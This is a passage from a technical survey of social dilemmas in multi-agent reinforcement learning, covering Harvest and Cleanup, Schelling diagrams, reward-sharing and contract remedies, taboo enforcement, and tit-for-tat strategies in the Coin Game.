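- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality: E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect reward: S = (Σᵢ tᵢ) / N
- Peace is the average number of agents on the map: P = (NT − Σᵢ bᵢ) / T

If two agents earn 30 and 10, the double sum in the equality formula is 40 and the denominator is 160, so E = 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. E is lowest when one agent takes everything. It is then 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. On the sustainability measure, agents that harvest steadily through 1,000 steps score about 500, and agents that run out of apples halfway through score about 250.

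Each measure can be misleading on its own. A group that ate only one apple, at step 900, would have a sustainability of 900. Gallego, who uses a language model to write policies for Cleanup as programs, reports a case in which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but efficiency was −2.87 because agents in that version lost points for cleaning.

### From overharvesting to territory

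Perolat and colleagues used the same kind of independent learners as the Gathering experiments. The agents could tag each other with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps but did not directly change anyone's score.

A single agent on a small map came close to the best possible policy, which leaves enough apples for regrowth. An agent trained with this method can therefore learn restraint when restraint increases its reward. Lack of skill is thus a less likely explanation for overharvesting here than for lone hunting in Wolfpack.

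Groups went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. The agents then learned to head for dense clusters and to stop tagging, because it brought them nothing. By about episode 900 they harvested so well that they emptied the map around the middle of each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

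Conflict between agents started a recovery around episode 1,500. Where apples were scarce, agents learned that tagging a rival left more for themselves, and they gradually began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels. Tagging always kept some agents off the map, so fewer were harvesting at any moment and the apples could grow back. The group therefore escaped the tragedy of the commons without any agent needing to learn restraint. When the experimenters disabled tagging, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

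Tagging also produced something like private property. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and collected more apples than they did. The apples in its territory generally kept growing, while the other eleven agents exhausted the rest of the map. An agent with a patch to itself bears the whole loss of future apples if it overharvests, so it has the same reason for restraint as an agent alone on the map.

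Perolat and colleagues then let all twelve agents tag and varied the walls. Returns were more unequal on maps where an agent could easily keep others out of a region. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance took most of the reward for a long time before the others caught up, and they never caught up when one region was also richer than the rest. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

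The game has no rules about property or population limits. Both emerged from a beam, a map and the agents' learning, and a two-by-two payoff table can't represent either. Perolat and colleagues point out that people who share a fishery also bargain, build consensus and appeal to officials, none of which these agents can do.

### Schelling diagrams

The economist Thomas Schelling had already found a compact way to draw dilemmas among many people. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, although one player said that nobody would mind a rule requiring helmets. Schelling assumes that everyone has the same two choices, and that each person's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many others choose each way. The whole game can then be drawn as two curves, which show the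 payoffs for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other players who cooperate.

Take five players who share a river. Each one who cleans pays 1 and adds 0.5 to everyone's payoff, including the cleaner's own.

| Other players who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cleaning | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Payoff for not cleaning | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

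A cleaner gets back only half of what it contributes, so defecting yields 0.5 more than cleaning in every column. If all five defect, each gets 0, and if all five clean, each gets 1.5. Greed is present because defecting yields 2 in the last column while cleaning yields 1.5, and fear is present because defecting yields 0 in the first column while cleaning yields −0.5.

Schelling also asks how small a group of cooperators can be and still do better than if nobody cooperated. The minimum here is three, since two cleaners get 0 each, which is no better than if nobody cleaned, while three get 0.5 each. When three players clean, the other two get 1.5 each. Du and colleagues note that a dilemma generally takes more coordination to resolve when this minimum is larger.

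In other games the curves cross. If one cleaner can make some apples grow, cleaning may bring a player more reward than not cleaning when nobody else cleans, but less once others do, as in Chicken. If a resource survives only when nearly everyone holds back, restraint may bring more reward only when the others also hold back, as in Stag Hunt.

### The many-player definition and its indexing problem

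Hughes and colleagues built their definition on these diagrams. As in the two-player case, the researcher supplies a cooperative and a defecting set of policies. When ℓ of the N players cooperate, R_c(ℓ) is the average payoff of the cooperators and R_d(ℓ) that of the defectors. The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

1. R_c(N) > R_d(0), so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection
2. R_c(N) > R_c(0), so mutual cooperation beats being exploited
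3. R_d(i) > R_c(i) for sufficiently small i (fear), for sufficiently large i (greed), or both

The two-player condition 2R > T + S has no counterpart here, so a group may do best when some of its members defect. In Cleanup, for example, if all five players cleaned full-time, nobody would eat the apples. Hughes and colleagues trained agents with a penalty for earning more than others, and in the successful groups two of the five did much of the cleaning. This kind of cooperation requires settling who cleans, a problem that doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma.

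The second condition does not work as printed because R_c(0), the average payoff of cooperators in a group with no cooperators, is undefined. Du and colleagues' review, *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), and the SocialJax paper all repeat the condition.

The third condition has a related fault. It compares a cooperator and a defector in groups with the same total number of cooperators, but a player who switches changes that total. In the river example, the printed comparison gives a difference of 1, the full cost of cleaning, although a player gains only 0.5 by not cleaning. If each cleaner added 1.5 to everyone's payoff instead of 0.5, cleaning would return 1.5 for a cost of 1, so every player would want to clean and there would be no dilemma. The printed inequality would still hold, because in any mixed group those who don't clean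 are better off by 1 than those who do.

Counting only the other players removes both faults. Let C(x) be the payoff for cooperating and D(x) the payoff for defecting when x others cooperate. The conditions become C(N − 1) > D(0), C(N − 1) > C(0), and D(x) > C(x) for small x, large x or both. Schelling already counted this way, switching to a population of n + 1 so that n was the number of other players. Hughes and colleagues also plot the right curves, R_c(ℓ + 1) against R_d(ℓ), so only their written conditions contain the error.

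Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, interpret R_c(0) as the payoff to a cooperator whose partners all defect, which makes the term meaningful. Among people playing Cleanup, such a cooperator collected about 150 apples, compared with 110 for a player in a group of defectors, so players had no reason to defect out of fear. They did have a reason to defect out of greed, since a lone defector collected 466 apples, compared with 372 for a member of a fully cooperative group.

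Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma by three conditions that do not require counting cooperators. An agent's cooperation must always raise the group's total reward, each agent must gain by defecting against at least one combination of the others' policies, and everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Because the conditions apply to each agent separately, the players need not be interchangeable. The first condition is strict, however. If the river is already clean, a fifth cleaner who leaves the orchard lowers the total, so a policy of constant cleaning would not count as cooperative.

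### Diagrams from trained agents

Researchers need actual policies to draw the curves for Harvest or Cleanup, as they do to fill in the payoff tables for Gathering. To get these policies for their 2018 diagrams, Hughes and colleagues altered the games. In Harvest, they stopped the cooperators from gathering apples where few remained. In Cleanup, they took the cleaning beam away from the defectors and gave the cooperators a small reward tied to the group's success.

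In SocialJax (ICLR 2026), Guo and colleagues trained agents with PPO in nine environments, changing only the rewards. They used policies trained on a reward shared by the whole group as cooperators and policies trained on each agent's own reward as defectors. They then ran mixed groups of the two for 30 episodes and plotted the average returns.

| Environment | Return, own reward | Return, common reward | Main motive to defect |
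|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 420 | fear |
| Harvest, two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 338 | fear |
| Cleanup | 0 | 970 | greed |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | greed |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | fear |

In Coop Mining, an agent can dig iron alone for 1 point, or dig gold with one to three others for 8 points each. In Cleanup, apples grew only when at least three agents cooperated. Agents trained on their own reward earned nothing in Cleanup, but their score alone is not enough to tell whether they were free-riding or had failed to learn to clean. Switching to common reward changes both the incentive and the difficulty of learning. It removes the motive to free-ride, and it also makes the value of cleaning easier to learn, because an agent that cleans is rewarded whenever anyone eats.

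SocialJax is fast because it uses JAX, a numerical library that can run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. A single copy of Cleanup runs at 1,100 steps a second, slower than the original's 2,700, but 4,096 copies together run at about 610,000. Guo and colleagues report that training was at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot on the same machine, which had one Nvidia A100 processor and 14 CPU cores. A billion steps of a simple two-player game took under 3 hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours for Melting Pot, depending on the training library. At that speed, a laboratory without a large computing cluster can train many policies for each diagram rather than a few.

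### What two curves can establish

A Schelling diagram shows that a player who must choose between two particular policies faces a dilemma, which is all the definition requires. But the agents in these games can learn countless other policies, and the diagram does not show whether one of them would earn a selfish agent more reward. Willis and colleagues found that selfish agents in Melting Pot's version of Mushrooms were overlooking behaviour that would have earned them more reward. If the defectors in the SocialJax diagram are also overlooking more rewarding behaviour, part of the apparent conflict of interest comes from the learning method.

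The cooperators may also fall short of the best achievable return. In Cleanup, agents that shared only part of their reward reached a return of 1,780, compared with 970 for agents with a common reward.

The fear in Harvest depends on how cooperators respond to defectors. On the open map, a single defector severely cut the other agents' returns by taking the last apple in patch after patch. The cooperators had learned to leave apples hanging and generally kept doing so with a defector present. A more flexible cooperator, which spared a patch while the others did the same but ate quickly once a defector arrived, would lose less to defectors, and the diagram would show less fear. The invented dodger in Gathering turned a prisoner's dilemma into Chicken in the same way.

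The motives for defecting can change when the players are different and the rules are somewhat different. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) based their diagrams on games played by a language model, which they told to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. In their extension of Harvest, where apples also vary in colour and ripeness, defectors scored higher however many others cooperated, so greed became a motive as well as fear. In their extension of Cleanup, greed was the only motive, as in SocialJax.

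Averaging creates another problem in Cleanup. Schelling's method assumes that only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are. A common reward is the same whichever team member eats the apples, so a team trained on it may settle on one agent that always cleans and another that always harvests. The diagram counts both as cooperators and plots their average return, although the cleaner may earn almost nothing and the harvester may behave just like a defector.

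The curves can also shift during training while the rules stay the same. Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams for agents that tagged and agents that did not, at two points in training. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the other agents. After 3,000 episodes, if there were already more than five non-taggers, adding another raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. By then each agent got higher returns by tagging, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to tag. The group's total return, however, was highest with seven non-taggers.

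## Changing the agents' rewards or the rules of the game

Agents that learned only from their own reward stripped the orchard in Harvest and left the river dirty in Cleanup. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. One changes the reward an agent learns from so that it also depends on how the other agents do. The other adds features to the game, such as payments between players, contracts or punishable offences. Both can produce cooperation, but critics can object that they do so by removing the dilemma.

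### Sharing rewards

In reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. An agent that receives rᵢ from the game then learns from:

rᵢ′ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ, summed over the other agents j

At s = 1 the agent is selfish. At s = 1/n every agent learns from the group's average reward.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, analysed a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4 in which each player keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. Two players who make the same choice swap equal amounts, so R and P stay the same. When only one defects, the defector keeps 4s and the cooperator receives 4(1 − s).

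| Share kept (s) | R | P | S | T | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | defect |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | defect |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | no difference |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | cooperate |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | cooperate |

Once each player keeps less than three quarters of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, cooperating earns a player more than defecting, whatever the other does. Greed and fear disappear at the same point because defecting always raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. If each player keeps a fraction s of its reward, a defector keeps s of the gain and takes on 3(1 − s) from the other's loss, and these amounts are equal at s = 3/4.

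Willis and colleagues call this limit the game's self-interest level. A high level means players need to care only a little about each other. For the Chicken and Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, the level is 2/3.

The level falls as groups grow. If a cooperator's benefit of 3 is split equally among all the other players, the level is 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for three players and 1/4 for ten. Sharing rewards equally can also make players give away more than necessary. If three players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation helps only one neighbour, equal sharing requires each player to give away two fifths of their reward. They can keep three quarters if each gives the rest only to the neighbour whose cooperation helps them.

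Harvest and Cleanup have no payoff table to solve, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated their levels by training. They started with seven selfish agents, lowered s in steps while training continued, and looked for the largest s at which the group's reward was not significantly below the best they measured. The level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. At 0.29, an agent weights an apple it eats two and a half times as much as an apple eaten by any one of the others. In Harvest, the average total reward jumped from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29.

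The test was deliberately hard because the agents started out selfish. Agents that had previously trained only alone also learned to cooperate at slightly larger values of s, though more slowly. The estimates therefore describe what it takes to get an already selfish group to cooperate, and a new group may need less. They are based on five training runs per setting.

In Cleanup, three of the selfish agents cleaned at the start of each episode, left for the orchard when apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After training with exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and ate no apples, and its reward came from its share of the other agents' apples.

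In both games, new agents did best when they shared rewards at the estimated level rather than fully. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent learn which of its actions were useful. An agent that receives the group's average reward is rewarded whenever any agent eats, even if it did nothing to help.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, saw this problem in a two-player Cleanup. They paid both agents the average of the two rewards, and in all ten runs one agent cleaned while the other did not. Greed can't explain the free-riding, because both agents received the same reward. Their alternative also rewards equality:

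u = (α·r_self^ρ + (1 − α)·r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, for example, returns of 2 and 2 are worth 2, while returns of 4 and 0 are worth 1. In a version where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten, and the pair earned 0.31 a step instead of 0.18. In the normal version, both cleaned in six runs. Wei and colleagues searched for good values of α and ρ beforehand.

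### Guilt and envy

Inequity aversion comes from a 1999 model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A person with this preference loses utility when others have more, and also when others have less:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other players. The α term is a crude model of envy and the β term of guilt.

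In the prisoner's dilemma above, guilt lowers T from 4 to 4 − 4β, and envy lowers S from 0 to −4α. Once β exceeds 1/4, greed disappears but fear remains, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Envy only makes being exploited worse, unless the game lets an envious player reduce the other's lead.

Rewards in Harvest and Cleanup arrive at different moments, so comparing them step by step would make an agent guilty at every bite. Hughes and colleagues replaced the rewards in the two comparison terms with running totals that fade over time:

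eᵢ(t) = γλ·eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. Every agent could see every other agent's total.

They trained groups of five in their 2018 experiments, and the two feelings helped in different games.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain, if most of the group is averse | Small gain with all five averse |
| Envy | No gain | Large gain, even with one averse agent |

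In Cleanup, an agent with a guilt penalty for eating more than the others can quickly reduce it by cleaning, which grows apples for them. In Harvest, the corresponding act is leaving an apple uneaten. Its effect on the others' totals depends on where the remaining apples are, so the guilt signal is noisy.

In Harvest, a single envious agent made the group's harvest sustainable by using the fining beam on agents that overharvested, but the fines destroyed much of what the group gained. In Cleanup, fining a free-rider makes the orchard less attractive but does not teach any agent to clean.

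When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. An agent that overharvests normally loses reward hundreds of steps later, when the apples have gone, but a penalty for being ahead or a fine from a neighbour comes almost at once. Part of the improvement therefore comes from making the consequences easier to learn.

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, gives each agent a preferred balance between its own reward and the others'. Guo and colleagues include it in SocialJax in this form:

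θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w·|θ_target − θ|

A target of 0° describes an individualist, 90° an altruist and 45° an agent that prefers equal rewards. If an agent with a 45° target earns 30 while the others average 10, θ is about 18° and the agent is penalized for deviating by 27°. The penalty is the same if it earns 10 and the others average 30. The designer can give each agent a different target, and Willis and colleagues report some evidence from Kevin McKee and others that mixed populations end up with more equal payoffs.

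### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Both methods treat a gap in rewards as a sign that someone is behaving selfishly. That inference fails when the players start out unequal. In the earlier example of two unequal prisoners, the repeat offender serves the longer sentence even after betraying a silent partner, so comparing their sentences would wrongly suggest that the silent partner was the selfish one.

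Demir and colleagues tested inequity aversion and social value orientation in a ten-player Harvest where an apple was worth 0.5 to half the agents and 1.5 to the rest. With inequity aversion, the poorer agents received such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the richer ones took all the remaining apples. With social value orientation, both types fired their beams equally often, but the poorer agents aimed at the richer ones. Removing a rich agent from the map narrowed the gap between the two groups, so social value orientation rewarded these attacks even though it was meant to encourage cooperation.

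Demir and colleagues' main correction is to rescale each agent's running total of rewards against its own past totals, subtracting the lowest so far and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. Applied to the prisoners, the same idea gives both of them 1 for betraying a silent partner, 0.67 for mutual silence, 0.33 for mutual betrayal and 0 for being betrayed. They also let the designer give stronger social preferences to agents with more power. Instead of letting every agent know all the others' rewards, they had agents pass on estimates when they saw each other. Together these changes raised returns in the unequal Harvest and ended the targeting of richer agents.

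However, judging an agent against its own record can be misleading. An agent that has only ever had a small share has a low maximum, so it may appear to be doing well when it reaches that maximum again.

### A reward for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a reward that ignores the other agents' welfare. An agent earns it by changing what others do:

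1. Agent k acts, and agent j's policy gives the probabilities of j's next action in light of what k did.
2. The method substitutes other actions that k might have taken and averages j's probabilities over them. The result is how j would behave without taking k's choice into account.
3. Agent k's influence on j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.
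4. The method adds up k's influence over all the other agents and combines it, suitably weighted, with k's ordinary reward.

Suppose agent j would turn left half the time on average, but turns left 90 per cent of the time after what agent k actually did. If j has only two options, k's influence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignores k, the influence is zero.

Groups with influence rewards collected more in both Harvest and Cleanup. In one run of Cleanup, the influencing agent stood still unless it was going for an apple. A neighbour could therefore tell from the influencer's movements that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and an agent at the river could tell from the influencer's stillness that no apples had grown yet.

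That first experiment gave the influencer access to the other agents' policies, which a separately built agent would not have. In a later experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and calculated its influence from those predictions. These agents still earned more as a group than the inequity-averse agents of 2018, without seeing one another's rewards.

Jaques and colleagues also let agents send messages, and rewarded them for messages that changed the listener's behaviour. The listener's actions were trained only on reward from the game, so listeners gained nothing by responding to useless messages. Agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

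Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions need not be cooperative, since an agent can also influence others by getting in their way. Still, rewarding influence improved cooperation, even though the reward did not depend on how well the others did. The selfish groups may therefore have lacked information about each other, and not only goodwill.

### Payments between agents

Players in the prisoner's dilemma cannot transfer payoffs or bind themselves to a promise. A second family of remedies lets them do so.

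With peer incentives, agents reward or penalise each other as they play. In one such method, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows how MATE alters the prisoner's dilemma. R becomes R + 2x, S becomes S + x and T becomes T − x. With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, both greed and fear disappear when x is greater than 1. If every payoff grows tenfold, x must be greater than 10, although the dilemma is otherwise the same.

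Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE, a method that adjusts to such changes. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the reply it sent from its own, or the lowest if it sent several.

If a defector exploits the same partner in every round, it reports 4, and the partner, whose average is 0, replies −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the partner with 4, swapping S and T. If the defector betrays the partner only once and the partner's average is still about 3, the reply is about −1, which leaves the defector with roughly what it would have earned by cooperating.

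With fixed rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in a twelve-player Harvest. When the rewards grew, shrank or oscillated during training, cooperation usually deteriorated under MATE but held up or recovered quickly under DRIVE.

Inequity aversion also did badly in these comparisons, partly because of the parameter settings. Altmann and colleagues set the guilt weight β to 0.05, which Hughes and colleagues had found effective in their own games. In Altmann's prisoner's dilemma, where R is −1, S is −3 and T is 0, this lowers T only to −0.15. Removing greed would require a β above 1/3, which brings T below R.

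DRIVE relies on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could lead to penalties for innocent agents. It also relies on the defector deducting the penalty from the reward it learns from. An owner who wanted their agent to defect successfully could leave that step out.

Under a binding contract, a defector can't choose whether to pay. *Get It in Writing* (2022), by Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, added formal contracts to Markov games. Demir and colleagues describe these contracts as transferring reward between agents according to whether the contract counts an agent's actions as cooperative or defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead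 of 0. Both players should then cooperate, so the payment never has to be made.

A contract about individual actions in a game like Harvest has to specify which actions trigger a payment. Taking the last apple in a patch is easy to judge, but taking the third of five is harder. Willis and colleagues object that such a contract may need terms for every combination of actions in every state. They prefer reward exchange because the players agree on one number before the game begins.

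### Taboos and silly rules

Members of a community also enforce rules when they were not harmed by the violation. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied how agents learn to do this. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, gathered 24 kinds of berry worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry.

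Agents could fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo changed colour in the other agents' view, though not in its own, and whichever agent punished it received 35 points, a net gain of 15. Other populations had a second taboo, on a harmless berry.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because the harm came too long after they ate them. With a taboo, agents first stopped punishing the innocent, then became good at punishing offenders, and finally learned to avoid the forbidden berries.

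The pointless second taboo sped this up. Populations with two forbidden berries ate fewer forbidden berries in total than populations with one, and spent less time poisoned. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing indiscriminately, but none with the extra taboo did. Köster and colleagues attribute the improvement to more offences early in training, which give agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders. The skill is the same for both berries.

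The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Each punishment of an offender lowers the group's total reward by a net 20 points, and punishing someone for eating a harmless berry has no direct benefit.

These results are more about how agents learn to enforce a rule than about conflicts of interest. Poison harms the agent that eats it, and berries grow back so fast that there is little competition for them. In many communities enforcement is itself a dilemma, since everyone benefits from order but would rather let others do the policing. Here the 15-point profit removes that problem. The taboo is also built into the environment, which marks offenders automatically, so the agents never have to agree on a rule.

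### Has the dilemma been solved or removed?

The main objection to changing rewards can be set out in five steps:

1. Players face a social dilemma only if the payoffs that guide their choices meet the conditions on R, P, S and T.
2. Remedies such as reward exchange change those payoffs until cooperating is the better choice.
3. Agents trained on the new payoffs therefore no longer face a dilemma.
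4. The original question was how selfish players who do face one could come to cooperate.
5. The agents' cooperation does not answer that question.

The table for reward exchange supports the objection, because at s = 0.7 there is neither greed nor fear, and a player who defects is making a mistake. Hughes and colleagues make a similar complaint about training agents on the group's total reward, which in their words "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". The complaint also applies to their own agents, since the experimenters chose how much guilt and envy to give them.

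Some of these remedies do not fully remove the dilemma. Guilt without envy leaves a Stag Hunt, where fear can still prevent cooperation. A common interest does not guarantee success either, as Wei's cleaner and free-rider show. But the objection's main point still holds, because cooperation is easier for agents whose rewards someone else has changed.

A more practical reply is that the original question may not matter to the designer. A company that owns every robot in a warehouse wants the goods moved and can give the robots whatever rewards achieve this. It measures success by the goods moved, as Hughes and colleagues measured it by the apples collected, so the gain is real even if no robot ever faced a dilemma.

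This reply works only when a single owner controls all the agents. Suppose two companies each choose between building an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects. If their profits follow the original table, with 3, 1, 0 and 4, each company does better with the defector, so the owners now face the dilemma that the agents faced before. The guilty agents of 2018 have the same weakness. Selfish partners could exploit them, so guilt worked only when most of the group shared it.

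Another approach draws on the fact that people often already care about fairness when they face a dilemma. In dictator games, where one person decides how much of a sum to give a stranger, most give between 10 and 50 per cent. Hughes and colleagues reproduced similar behaviour with two agents in separate rooms. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own apples to the other room, envious agents pressed one that took apples from a richer neighbour without gaining any themselves, and selfish agents pressed neither.

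If evolution gave people such preferences, agents with them built in are a reasonable model of how people cooperate. But this reply is incomplete without an explanation of how the preferences spread when selfish neighbours could exploit the individuals who had them. Hughes and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured fairness, but leave open whether evolving agents would acquire it.

The strongest answer to the objection that changing the payoffs leaves the original question unanswered is to let selfish players change the payoffs, since they start in the original dilemma and resolve it themselves. Willis and colleagues argue that a self-interested agent may be irrational to adopt built-in preferences, but that a voluntary exchange can be in its interest. Two selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma expect 1 each. If both sign an agreement to keep 70 per cent of their rewards, they can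 expect 3 each, so both should sign.

This way out of the dilemma requires players to be able to make binding promises, which the prisoner's dilemma does not allow. They must also be able to transfer reward and must expect to do worse without a deal. Willis and colleagues point out that in Chicken, a player who is sure the other will swerve expects a payoff of 4 from driving on, and so has no reason to sign an agreement that brings 3.

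In groups of more than two, players can also free-ride by staying out of an agreement to share rewards. Suppose each of three players can either take 1 or give 1.5 to each of the others. All get 1 if nobody cooperates and 3 if everybody does. If two of them agree to keep half their rewards and give each other the rest, both will cooperate and get 1.5 instead of 1. The third player gets 4 by staying out and only 3 by joining. If the agreement takes effect only when all three sign, staying out brings 1 instead of 3, so each player has a reason to join.

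## Reciprocity and learning that anticipates the other learner

Selfish players who cannot sign agreements or pay each other can still make cooperation worthwhile by reciprocating it. Tit-for-tat does this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defection and retaliation are each a single visible move. In a game where defecting takes many steps, an agent must first recognise a defection and then work out how much punishment would make it unprofitable. Some researchers have programmed agents to do this, while others have looked for learning methods that lead selfish agents to reciprocate without being programmed to.

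### The Coin Game

Lerer and Peysakhovich built a small game in which two players, red and blue, move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five grid. When the grid has no coin, a red or blue one appears at a random spot with probability 0.1 at each step. A player collects a coin by moving onto it and gets 1 point whatever its colour. But if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

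The payoffs can be calculated for one red coin and one blue coin, assuming that when both players want the same coin, each gets it half the time. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour, and defecting means taking any coin.

- If both cooperate, each collects one coin and loses nothing, so R = 1.
- If both defect, each collects one coin on average but loses 2 points half the time, so P = 1 − 1 = 0.
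- If only one defects, the defector always gets its own coin and gets the other's half the time, so T = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The cooperator gets its own coin half the time and loses 2 points the other half, so S = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

These numbers meet all four conditions for a social dilemma, with both greed (1.5 > 1) and fear (0 > −0.5). They are the familiar payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4, each reduced by 1 and then halved, so the Coin Game is the same prisoner's dilemma spread over a grid.

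The grid still makes a difference, because agents must learn to collect coins before they can face any dilemma about whose coins to collect, and to retaliate, an agent must reach the next coin first. Other limits of the matrix game remain, since the players are interchangeable and the colours nearly label each coin "cooperate" or "defect".

### Tit-for-tat without labelled moves

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent uses a strategy they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It works as follows:

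1. Before the game, train two pairs of policies. One pair learns from the sum of both players' rewards and becomes cooperative. The other pair learns selfishly and takes every coin.
2. Start the game with the cooperative policy, and compare each of the partner's actions with what a cooperative partner would have done.
3. If they differ, simulate many copies of the game. Half begin with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and all continue cooperatively. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain from deviating.
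4. Add this gain to a running total. While the total stays below a threshold, keep cooperating.
5. When the total crosses the threshold, work out how many steps of the selfish policy would cost the partner more than it gained. Play selfishly for that long, reset the total to zero and return to cooperation.

For example, a thief gains 1 point from a stolen coin. Each player earns 1 point per pair of coins when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, so the thief earns 2 points fewer over two pairs if both defect than if both cooperate.

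Lerer and Peysakhovich played the strategies against each other in 1,000 games per pairing. The table gives the average points of the player on the left.

| | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Two amTFT agents scored nearly as much as two cooperators. Against a defector, amTFT lost only 14 points, while a cooperator lost 56. A partner of amTFT scored 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. The results also match the derived payoffs, except that S is lower than expected. Dividing the scores by 68 gives R = 1, P = 0.03, S = −0.82 and T = 1.6. These values fit the derivation if a defector wins about 60 per cent of the contested coins instead of half.

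Judging the partner by its gains rather than its actions was essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a strategy that defected forever once the partner took an unexpected action. Even a partner taking a different route to its own coin set off permanent retaliation, so two such agents scored 2 each, no better than two defectors.

An amTFT agent can also teach a selfish learner to cooperate. A selfish learner trained against a fixed cooperator or a fixed defector learned to take every coin. When it trained against a fixed amTFT agent, it learned to cooperate, and both players ended up with more points. An owner who cares only about their own agent's score therefore has a reason to choose amTFT over a purely greedy agent, even though training the amTFT agent's cooperative policy required shared rewards.

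The strategy needs a simulator of the game that includes the partner's rewards. It also assumes that any two cooperative policies fit together and divide the total reward in the same way. That holds in the Coin Game, but not in Cleanup, where two agents can each follow a good plan and both wait for the other to clean. The programmer also builds in the reciprocity, and Foerster and colleagues object that such methods write cooperation into the algorithm instead of letting it emerge from learning.

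### Anticipating the other's learning step

Foerster and colleagues proposed an alternative called learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. It was the first well-known method of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns while taking into account how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns.

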